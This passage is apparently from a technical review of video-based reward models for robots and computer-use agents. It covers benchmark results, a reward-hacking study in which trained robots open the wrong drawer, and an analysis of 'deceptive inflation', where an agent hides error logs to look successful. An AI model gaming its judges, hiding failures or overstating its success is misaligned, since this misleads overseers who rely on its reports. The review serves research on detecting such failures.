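| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without robot training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B without robot training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Different kinds of mistakes can produce the same average error. An error of about 0.67 could mean that a model scores two thirds of the videos one point too low, which might do little harm in training. It could also mean that the model gives a 5 instead of a 1 on one video in six and scores the rest correctly. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example of the second, more dangerous kind of mistake, in which RoboReward 4B gave a 4 and RoboReward 8B gave a 5 to an attempt that deserved a 1.

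Errors also varied between data sources. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot, roughly twice its overall error.

When Lee and colleagues removed all the made-up failures from training, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Removing only the clipped videos raised the error to 1.075. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common.

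These results partly reflect how the researchers built the test, because its failures outside RoboArena came from the same relabelling and clipping as the training data. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, training on made-up failures barely changed the error, which was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. Lee and colleagues argue that a general reward model still needs made-up failures, because RoboArena covers only one type of robot. That is plausible, but the benchmark has no real failures by other robots to check it against.

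Liang and colleagues recorded 976 new videos at three institutions, in scenes that none of the compared models had trained on. The videos show six types of body, including human hands, and three of the six were also absent from Robometer's training data. The researchers measured value-order correlation on the successful videos. They also tested whether each model's final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order, using Kendall's $\tau$:

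$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

| Model | Order correlation | Ranking ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

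If no two scores are equal, a $\tau$ of 0.64 means that 82% of the pairs are in the right order. Robometer also did better than RoboReward when trained only on RoboReward's data, so its advantage does not come only from having more videos.

Liang and colleagues also trained versions without some of the components. Using only demonstrations and the progress loss gave an order correlation of 0.93 but a $\tau$ of only 0.31. Adding comparisons that needed no failed attempts raised $\tau$ to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Order correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so measuring it alone would have missed almost all of the improvement.

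Made-up comparisons helped more than real failures in that test. In a smaller simulation experiment, where failed attempts made up about half of the training data, the failures helped more. Comparisons among demonstrations raised $\tau$ from 0.63 to 0.74, and failures raised it to 0.92.

Newer models have since overtaken both. *FLORA* (October 2026) reports an error of 0.400 on RoboRewardBench for its own Flora-Rewarder and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra, against 0.665 for RoboReward 8B and 0.750 for Robometer. On Robometer's ranking test, GPT-6 Astra had a $\tau$ of 0.82 and Flora-Rewarder 0.72, so a general-purpose model can now rank robot attempts better than models trained specifically to do so.

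The exact scores depend on how researchers run the test. *FLORA* took earlier reward models' scores from those models' papers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) retested RoboReward 8B and found an error of 1.11 on the benchmark. *Robo2Process* (2026) measured 0.996 on the RoboArena videos, where Lee and colleagues had reported 0.768. A gap as small as the one between RoboReward 8B and GPT-5 mini is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

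### Training policies on the two rewards

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether a reward model's accuracy on recordings predicts how well a robot learns from it. For three tasks, they trained policies using versions of a reward model from different stages of its training and the VLM it started from. The correlation between the reward's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.83. These versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, so the result shows that large differences in accuracy matter. It is weaker evidence that accuracy helps in choosing between two good reward models with similar errors.

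They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that the reward model had not been trained on. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. In each run the arm practised for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, and received a reward only at the end of each attempt. The table shows success rates in per cent, each from 20 test attempts.

| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
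|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Person judging success | 75 | 90 |

With 20 attempts, 80% and 90% differ by only two successes, but the improvement over the starting policy is far too large to be chance. Replacing the person with RoboReward lowered performance moderately on one task and perhaps not at all on the other.

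Robometer did better than RoboReward in its own robot tests. Liang and colleagues started from $\pi_0$, a robot policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at the task. After at most 45 minutes of practice, the success rate was 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. In a second experiment, the task had two stages, and the reward model determined when the robot could move on to the second. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

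Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Because the reward model also determined when an attempt was finished, these false positives both rewarded the wrong behaviour and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it.

The test was harder for RoboReward in one respect, because its designers had trained it to score finished attempts, not to detect success while the robot was still moving. Liang and colleagues also used the 4B version, which has a higher error on RoboRewardBench than the 8B version that Lee and colleagues used on their robot. But the larger version also has the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues found that opening the wrong drawer became more common in all three training runs with RoboReward 8B.

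### Disagreements with human raters

A robot can reach a final state that satisfies the instruction, but in a way that a person watching would object to. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, compared the human scores in RoboArena with the outputs of three reward models: ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, another VLM fine-tuned to estimate progress. They checked whether each model ranked pairs of attempts at the same task in the same order as people did, using every pair that people had scored differently.

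The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

In one video that Tian and colleagues recorded themselves, a two-armed robot had to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some of them outside the plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

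Some of the disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over the whole video. ReWiND's score for a frame estimates the progress so far, so an attempt that rises steadily through 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 totals 2.5. An attempt that scores 0 on the first frame and 0.7 on the other four totals 2.8, although it never finishes. The test also left out RoboReward and Robometer, so it does not show how well their scores match people's judgments on the harder tasks.

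Tian and colleagues blame the lack of "bad" robot data. To test this, they added information about failures to GVL's prompt in three steps:

1. They described common failures in words, based on comments by RoboArena's evaluators. This brought little or no improvement.
2. They added images from real videos of these failures. Agreement with people improved by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, where failures are easy to see. It did not improve on using tools.
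3. They added a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. Agreement then improved by about 10% even on pouring and using tools.

Nobody had labelled the moment-by-moment rewards, so the researchers used GVL to score pairs of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. The method therefore needs human preferences between attempts, but no frame-by-frame labels.

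The failures in the prompt came from the same tasks as the test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that examples of failure at a task help a model judge that task, but it does not show how far the benefit extends to new tasks.

Tian and colleagues argue that more videos could solve the problem even though a camera can't record force or touch, because people can judge these attempts without such measurements. They argue that another proposal, having reward models report how uncertain they are, also requires examples of failures, because successes alone can't be used to measure how often a model wrongly accepts failures.

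### Datasets of failure and recovery

Several projects in late 2026 provide such data. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a pretrained robot policy on 85 simulated tasks and kept all 124,354 recordings, of which 85,969 were failures. For 29,500 recordings, they labelled when something went wrong, which of 36 failure types it was, what remained undone and whether the robot recovered. A VLM drafted the labels, and people checked some of them.

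Their progress labels do not depend on time. Suppose a task has $m$ phases with $n_1, \dots, n_m$ steps, and the robot has so far completed, and not undone, $c_1, \dots, c_m$ of them. Its progress is the average share of steps completed per phase:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{c_m}{n_m}\right).$$

In a task with two phases of two steps each, a robot that has completed three steps has progress of $\frac12(1 + \frac12) = 0.75$. Progress stays at 0.75 while the robot waits, and falls to 0.25 if it drops the object and undoes two steps.

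Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 4B version of Qwen3-VL to predict progress, final success and the details of any failure. At each evaluation point $k$, the policy's reward is

$$r_k = \hat A_k - \hat A_{k-1} + d_k \hat T_k - p_k^{\text{type}} - d_k\, p_k^{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\hat A_k$ is the predicted progress and $\hat T_k$ is the predicted success. The penalty $p_k^{\text{type}}$ applies when the model detects a failure such as a slipping grasp, and $p_k^{\text{out}}$ applies to conditions that are unmet at the end. The factor $d_k$ is 1 at the end of an attempt and 0 before.

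On five simulated tasks, the starting policy succeeded in 38.0% of attempts. Practice raised this to 40.8% with the simulator's own success reward, 40.0% with learned progress and success rewards, and 50.6% when failure penalties were added to the learned rewards. The penalties produced the larger gain by teaching the policy which behaviour to avoid, not by making the reward model more accurate. The reward model without failure predictions had a slightly lower progress error (0.086 compared with 0.096), and both models were almost perfect at telling final successes from failures.

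Zhao and colleagues tested both models on tasks the models had trained on. RoboReward and Robometer did much worse at judging the same recordings, but they hadn't trained on those tasks. The results therefore don't show that RoboFailAtlas would produce a better reward model for real robots.

In *FIERCE*, Tan and colleagues explain why predicting failure separately can help even when progress estimates are correct. A robot that pushes a misaligned plug towards its socket appears to make progress, but it may jam the plug. Success is more likely if the robot pulls the plug back to realign it, even though this looks like a setback. Their model therefore also uses the robot's next planned actions to predict the risk of failure, which they subtract when computing the training reward.

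Wang and colleagues marked mistakes by hand in 3,156 recordings of real robots moving parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of these recordings, the robot makes a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, and then recovers. The recordings are useful for teaching a reward model that progress can fall and rise again, but they include no attempts that end in failure.

As in the cup clip, moments at different stages can look alike, such as a bottle in the gripper before and after scanning. To avoid averaging the possibilities, Wang and colleagues' model keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts several possible levels of progress. It then selects whichever of the likely levels is closest to its previous estimate.

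On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, this choice reduced the average error from 6.0 percentage points with the median to 3.3. It did not help on the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contained mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, so their effect as a reward is unknown.

*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released a broader test in November. It contains 1,101 recordings of 90 tasks, and 60% of the recordings are unsuccessful or stop before the task is finished. The first two columns below show how often a model correctly judged which of two frames from the same video showed more progress, or that the two were about equal. The third column shows how often the model's final score fell in the correct third of the scale. All figures are percentages.

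| Model | Frames from successes | Frames from unsuccessful videos | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.5 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Yuheng-27B | 80.9 | 69.4 | 78.7 |
| Yuheng-4B | 78.7 | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 72.9 | 59.0 | 57.3 |
| Robometer | 80.1 | 63.2 | 54.6 |

Robometer was almost as good as the best models on successes, but its final score was in the wrong third for nearly half of the videos. Yuheng-4B started from the same VLM and trained on only 16,321 recordings, compared with Robometer's million. Yuheng-4B's labels describe what the robot has accomplished, not how much time has passed. When Liu and colleagues trained a version on time-based labels, that version's error per frame was about twice as high.

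The two Yuheng models and GPT-6 Astra also had the help of images from a demonstration of the task, each labelled with the progress made by that point. RoboReward and Robometer can't use such images. People checked the test's correct answers, but these came from the same labelling method as Yuheng's training data, which may also have favoured Yuheng.

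## Judging computer-use agents from screen recordings

A *computer-use agent* operates a computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Like a robot learning a task, it needs a judge to decide whether it did what the user asked, such as adding a table to a report and saving the file. OSWorld, a widely used set of 369 computer tasks, has a script for each task that inspects the machine afterwards. Writing a script for every request a user might make is impractical, so researchers increasingly use a VLM to judge a recording of the run. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), one such model's verdicts matched those of human experts on 76.6% of runs.

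### A reward model that sees only the screen

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge called ExeVRM by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL. It receives the user's instruction and a screenshot taken after each action, and predicts whether the run fulfilled the instruction. It does not use the agent's commands or written reasoning, so it can judge any agent, or a person, in the same way.

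The 53,000 training examples come from three sources. About 23,000 are recordings of people using desktop computers, and 7,000 are runs from ScaleCUA, a dataset that also covers phones. The other 23,000 show 30 different agents attempting 361 OSWorld tasks. OSWorld's scripts labelled 32% of these attempts successful.

The first two sources consist mostly of successes, so Song and colleagues made failures from them by changing the instruction, as RoboReward's designers did with robot videos. GPT-5.2 wrote the new instructions, which had to make sense in the same program. It also had to explain each mismatch and identify the step where the mismatch first became evident. For example, if someone makes a heading bold, the new instruction might ask for italics, and the mismatch appears when they click the bold button.

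Most of a screen stays the same from one step to the next, while the evidence may be a few characters in a spreadsheet cell. ExeVRM divides each screenshot into small patches and discards many of them using two rules:

- *Spatial pruning* joins neighbouring patches that look alike and drops any connected region of more than 40, such as an empty desktop.
- *Temporal pruning* compares each patch with the last distinct version at the same position. It drops the patch if their cosine similarity is above 0.9999.

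A patch is kept only if it passes both the spatial and temporal pruning tests. If an agent ticks a box and later unticks it, temporal pruning keeps both changes. A deletion is easier to miss. If the agent deletes a paragraph and leaves a blank page, the patches there have changed, but spatial pruning can drop them as part of a large uniform area. The model then receives nothing new at that position, just as it would if the paragraph were still there.

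A 4B model reached 77.6% accuracy with spatial pruning alone, 80.3% with temporal pruning alone and 80.1% with both. Song and colleagues suspect that spatial pruning sometimes removes decisive details. They still use both, because the combination needs the least memory and makes training on sharper images practical. Raising the resolution from 360 to 720 lines increased the 8B model's recall, the share of successes it classifies correctly, from 80.5% to 87.7%.

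ExeVRM also predicts when a failed run first went wrong. The measure is the overlap between the predicted interval $\hat I$ and the true one $I$:

$$\mathrm{tIoU} = \frac{|\hat I \cap I|}{|\hat I \cup I|}.$$

If the error lasts from second 10 to second 14 and the model predicts seconds 12 to 18, the two intervals share 2 of the 8 seconds they cover together, which gives 0.25. A model can't score well by marking the whole video, because this increases the total time covered. ExeVRM had a higher overlap than every other model in the comparison.

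The main test contained 789 recordings, about half of them successes. The table shows accuracy by operating system, then overall accuracy and recall, all in per cent.

| Recordings | ExeVRM 8B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, agents | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.4 |
| Ubuntu, people | 84.0 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| macOS and Windows | 89.0 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Android | 83.5 | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| All, accuracy | 84.7 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
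| All, recall | 87.7 | 66.5 | 76.7 |

ExeVRM's lead over GPT-5.2 disappears in the first row, where the failures are real. Two other general models, Seed-2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored higher than ExeVRM there, at 85.1% and 84.6%. In the other rows, most failures are successful recordings paired with a rewritten instruction, the kind of failure ExeVRM was trained on. The first row covers only ten tasks, too few to show which model is best, but it is the closest to what a judge would evaluate in training. Song and colleagues report that ExeVRM has trouble with long agent runs. For example, it can label a run a failure because the agent clicked several wrong cells before finding the right one.

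ExeVRM has high recall, but the published figures imply that it wrongly accepted about 18% of failures overall and 28% on Android. GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted about 15% overall, so ExeVRM's advantage over GPT-5.2 comes from recognising more successes.

### Judging the outcome and judging each step

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, uses real failures throughout. Its 272 runs by seven agents come from OSWorld's public records and cover ten categories of software. The team left out tasks that no agent solved or that almost all solved, and runs of 25 steps or more. People then labelled 139 runs as successes and 133 as failures. A run that met the request but caused harmful side effects counted as a failure.

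They also labelled 346 individual steps. A step counts as correct if it makes eventual success more likely, so a run can contain both correct and incorrect steps whether it succeeds or fails. The team chose steps that were hard to judge, such as mistakes that looked reasonable at the time.

The best single model, GLM-4.5V, was noticeably worse at judging steps than outcomes. Precision is the share of accepted runs or steps that were actually good.

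| Judge | Outcome precision | Outcome recall | Step precision | Step recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, stricter prompt | 82.9 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| GLM-4.5V, more lenient prompt | 76.8 | 92.8 | 64.0 | 89.0 |
| Three judges, unanimous | 89.8 | 56.8 | 81.7 | 48.9 |

The method in the last row uses three judges, GLM-4.5V with each of the two prompts and a second model, and gives a verdict only when all three agree. It accepts 9 failed runs, compared with 22 for GLM-4.5V with the stricter prompt alone. But it gives no verdict on about a third of the runs and more than half of the steps. The team did not train an agent with this method, so it is unknown whether an agent would have learned most from the discarded runs.

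The team also examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors. Faulty reasoning caused 19. In one case, the model recognized that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, but further reasoning led it to the wrong answer. Another 16 came from misreading the screen, such as missing that the last few characters of a line had no strikethrough. Misunderstanding the agent's action caused 9, and lack of knowledge about the software caused 8. For example, the model accepted magnifying the whole screen when the user had asked for larger text. Only one error occurred because the screenshots lacked the necessary evidence.

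### When the agent says it has finished

Unlike ExeVRM, many judges also read what the agent wrote. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the newest large benchmark, tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs from websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges received the last five screenshots and the agent's actions and reasoning.

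Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%. On 284 difficult runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what a judge would get by rejecting every run, since 70% of them were failures. Every model's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, and these errors made up two thirds of the total. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5% of the failed runs in the difficult set.

The agent's text helps explain this. Removing it changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with moderate randomness. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success can therefore pass. But removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average. The actions contain evidence, such as what the agent typed on a page that no longer appears in the screenshots.

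Sun and colleagues trained a judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, on nearly 100,000 judgements that strong models agreed on, then trained it further on false successes. It caught 57.6% of the difficult failures, up from 14.1% before training. They estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 judgements, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

### What the recording leaves out

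Reading the screen more accurately does not help when the evidence never appeared on it. The only error of this kind in CUARewardBench involved an agent that had to use the image editor GIMP to compress a picture to under 600 kilobytes. The agent succeeded, but no screenshot showed the file's size.

Saving a file can raise the same problem. If an agent saves with a keyboard shortcut and the program doesn't visibly confirm it, the screen looks the same whether or not the file was saved. A judge that reads the agent's actions would at least have a record of the keypress. A background command can also change a setting without changing the screen, and a warning may appear and vanish between two screenshots. A script can check the file or setting directly.

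Suppose 100 recordings look identical and the agent saved the file in 80 of them. A judge can do no better than score each one 0.8. An agent trained on that score gains nothing by saving, and if earlier reward counts for more, it does slightly better by skipping the extra step. The 80% save rate behind the judge's score can then fall towards zero without any change in the recordings.

### How hiding a failure can earn more reward

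Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for human evaluators in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The training method they study infers a reward from comparisons, as RL-VLM-F does, but the comparisons are between whole runs and are made by people. The agent sees the full state, but the people see only part of it.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that requires them. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can stop after installing the drivers, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or do so with a command that hides error messages. The agent gets a reward of 1 for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. A failed CUDA installation reduces the reward by 5, and hiding the failure reduces it by a further $r$.

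After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers are installed, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Let $p_H$ be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing this log. The run then appears to be worth

$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H(-4-r) = 1 - p_H(5+r).$$

A failure in plain view is worth $1 - 5 = -4$, so hiding it looks better whenever $p_H < 5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, the evaluator has to be at least 83% sure of a hidden failure to remove the incentive to hide it. The table assumes that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that $p_H = 0.5$.

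| What the agent does | True expected value | Value as it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Attempts CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favours hiding the errors, although logging them is better. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different mistake. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop, which is worth 1. But with $p_H = 0.9$, the evaluator suspects a hidden failure, so stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Attempting CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. To avoid suspicion, the agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail. This is *overjustification*, which means giving up too much value to make a good impression.

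Their theorem is that these are the only two ways to go wrong. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its return as it appears to the evaluator. Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but performs worse. The difference between apparent and true performance (apparent minus true) is then larger for the trained policy, so the evaluator must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Deceptive inflation means that the evaluator overestimates the trained policy more and the policy looks better. Overjustification means that the evaluator underestimates it less and it performs worse. Neither definition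 requires an intention to deceive.

To show that the algorithm learns the apparent return, the theorem assumes that people choose between runs according to a noisy but rational rule and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons. These assumptions are unnecessary when a model scores runs directly, because its score is already the apparent return. The rest of the argument applies if the model stays fixed, its score depends only on the recording, the same run always produces the same recording, and the score is on the same scale as true success. Even then, the conclusion is about the policy with the highest score, which real training may not reach.

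Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. This assumption fails for the judges in OSReward because it leaves out an agent that reports on its own work. Such reports give the agent another way to look successful to a judge that reads them.

Telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator can see and believes led to the best policy in three of four test cases, but not in the one in the table. In that case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent tried to hide errors, so the algorithm cannot infer from the comparisons how the evaluator values each kind of success separately.

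### Agents trained against these judges

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained two agents on OSWorld tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and the operating system. They compared rewards from OSWorld's scripts with rewards from three model judges. Their own judge, SeekJudge, first summarises every step in text. It then runs focused queries on single screenshots, so the decisive image isn't processed alongside dozens of others. The table shows success rates (%) on held-out tasks, as measured by the scripts.

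| Reward in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

SeekJudge leads the scripts by an average of 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Some of this lead may come from the form of its reward, which gives partial credit and also scores individual steps. The scripts also make mistakes, such as rejecting valid solutions that their writers did not foresee.

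Wan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 56.2% of its attempts at the training tasks when the scripts supplied the reward, and in 48.9% when SeekJudge did. The scripts also measured success, so an agent trained on them could learn exactly what they check for, including their mistakes. The scripts' advantage did not carry over to the held-out tasks.

Qwen3-VL-8B did worse on both sets of tasks when trained with CUAJudge than when trained with the scripts. This may be because the model learned to produce runs that CUAJudge wrongly accepted. If so, its pass rate under CUAJudge would have risen faster during training than its pass rate under the scripts.

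Another approach is to make the agent produce better evidence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes SmartSnap, which trains agents to complete a task and also capture screenshots that prove they did. In the GIMP case, for instance, the agent could have settled the question by opening the file's properties to show its size. But the extra steps take time, and rewarding proof too generously would encourage overjustification.

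## A robot trained to open the wrong drawer

An agent's success rate can rise during training while one kind of failure also becomes more common. In the Assemble-Nut experiment, reward hacking was easy to notice because the VLM's reward rose while Gumbsch and colleagues measured no true success. Luo and colleagues studied a case that is harder to notice. Their test, CriticHack, trains a robot policy against a fixed reward model that sees only camera images, then uses the simulator's record of every object's position to determine what the robot did.

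### More successes and more wrong drawers

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a chest by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A *wrong-object failure* is an attempt in which the robot fails at the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Of its 512 test attempts, 17.2% were successes and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Most of the other 68.7% were failures with little progress.

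Each training run consisted of 5,040 practice attempts. Five runs used Robometer's success probability at the end of each attempt as the reward, and five used the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Three more used RoboReward 8B. Another three used the reward from Robometer's published training recipe, which also counts progress along the way and treats an attempt as finished once the success probability exceeds 0.6. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column counts every attempt in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer, even if it also opened the middle one.

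| Reward in training | Success | Wrong drawer instead | Upper drawer opened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's own signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Before training, the robot opened the wrong drawer in about one in six of its failures. After training with Robometer, it did so in one in three. This share rose in every run with a learned reward, while the small change in training with the simulator's signal was within the margin of error. Since the task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

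Liang and colleagues presented Robometer as more reliable than RoboReward, which often gave top scores for picking up the wrong object. In this task, the two rewards increased wrong-object failures by about the same amount. Robometer's recipe did not help because its test for a finished attempt also accepts attempts on the wrong object. In a related set of drawer attempts, the test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

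Luo and colleagues then ran the policies without further training on a real arm, using a chest of drawers built to match the simulated one. For each reward, they ran 40 trials of the policy from each of three training runs. They also ran 120 trials of the starting policy. The table shows percentages of 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10.8 | 8.3 |
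| Trained with Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained with the simulator's signal | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The two trained groups differ by only three successes, so their success rates are nearly the same. The difference in wrong-drawer failures is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the effect is uncertain. However, each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three policies trained with the simulator's signal.

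### How the accuracy check passed

Robometer separated successes from failures, and the robot's success rate rose in training. These are the two checks an engineer would normally make before trusting a reward model.

A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.539.

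The first figure hides the second because it is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong drawers and 352 were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. Together they give

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened with a second starting policy, which had already trained on both reward models. Across the attempts recorded before and during its further training, successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 37% of the time, but the overall AUROC was 0.813. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring attempts opened the wrong drawer.

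To find the cause, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same recordings again. These are Robometer's average scores:

| Instruction given to Robometer | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The scores depend heavily on the kind of task but barely on which drawer the instruction names. An instruction about a cup reduces them almost to zero, but when the instruction names the top drawer, recordings of the middle drawer opening score even higher than before. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake. When the instruction named the top drawer, its scores averaged 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

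Both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but those pairs rarely require such a fine distinction. Robometer's pairs come from different tasks across a very large collection, so the two tasks usually differ in much more than which of two similar objects the robot moves. Liang and colleagues found that, given new videos of different tasks, Robometer picked the one matching the instruction 97.6% of the time. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues had a language model write the wrong instructions. Their prompt told the model not to switch to another instance of the same object for scores of 3 and 4, and it did not ask for such a switch at lower scores. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

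### How a failure can grow alongside success

The second check passed because of how training redistributes a policy's behaviour. The idealised rule introduced earlier multiplies each attempt's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales, where $R$ is the attempt's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for changing the policy. If every attempt with outcome $c$ had the same score $r_c$, the outcome's share would change from $p_0(c)$ to

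$$p_\beta(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\beta}}.$$

Robometer's average score on the starting policy's attempts was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With $\beta = 0.5$, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Starting share | Average score | $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
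| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Training raises the shares of both successes and wrong drawers and lowers the share of other failures. In this example, the share of wrong drawers would rise if their score were anything above about 0.31. When training is light, meaning that $\beta$ is large, an outcome's share rises if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts.

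Using one average score per outcome is a simplification, because the rule weights each attempt separately and high scores count disproportionately. Two attempts that score 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.5, but with $\beta = 0.1$ their average weight is about 27 times that of two attempts that both score 0.5. The spread of the scores matters more as $\beta$ gets smaller.

Luo and colleagues avoided this simplification by reweighting all 512 attempts individually. They chose $\beta$ so that the average reward rose as much as it had in actual training. The rule then predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer openings. The measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The rule correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the increase in wrong-drawer openings, possibly because real training also produces behaviour that the starting policy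 never showed.

The second starting policy gives more direct evidence of where the wrong-drawer errors came from. Luo and colleagues ran the same 2,560 test attempts before and after training with Robometer. Of the attempts that had first failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer errors. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer errors, and 50 wrong-drawer errors became successes.

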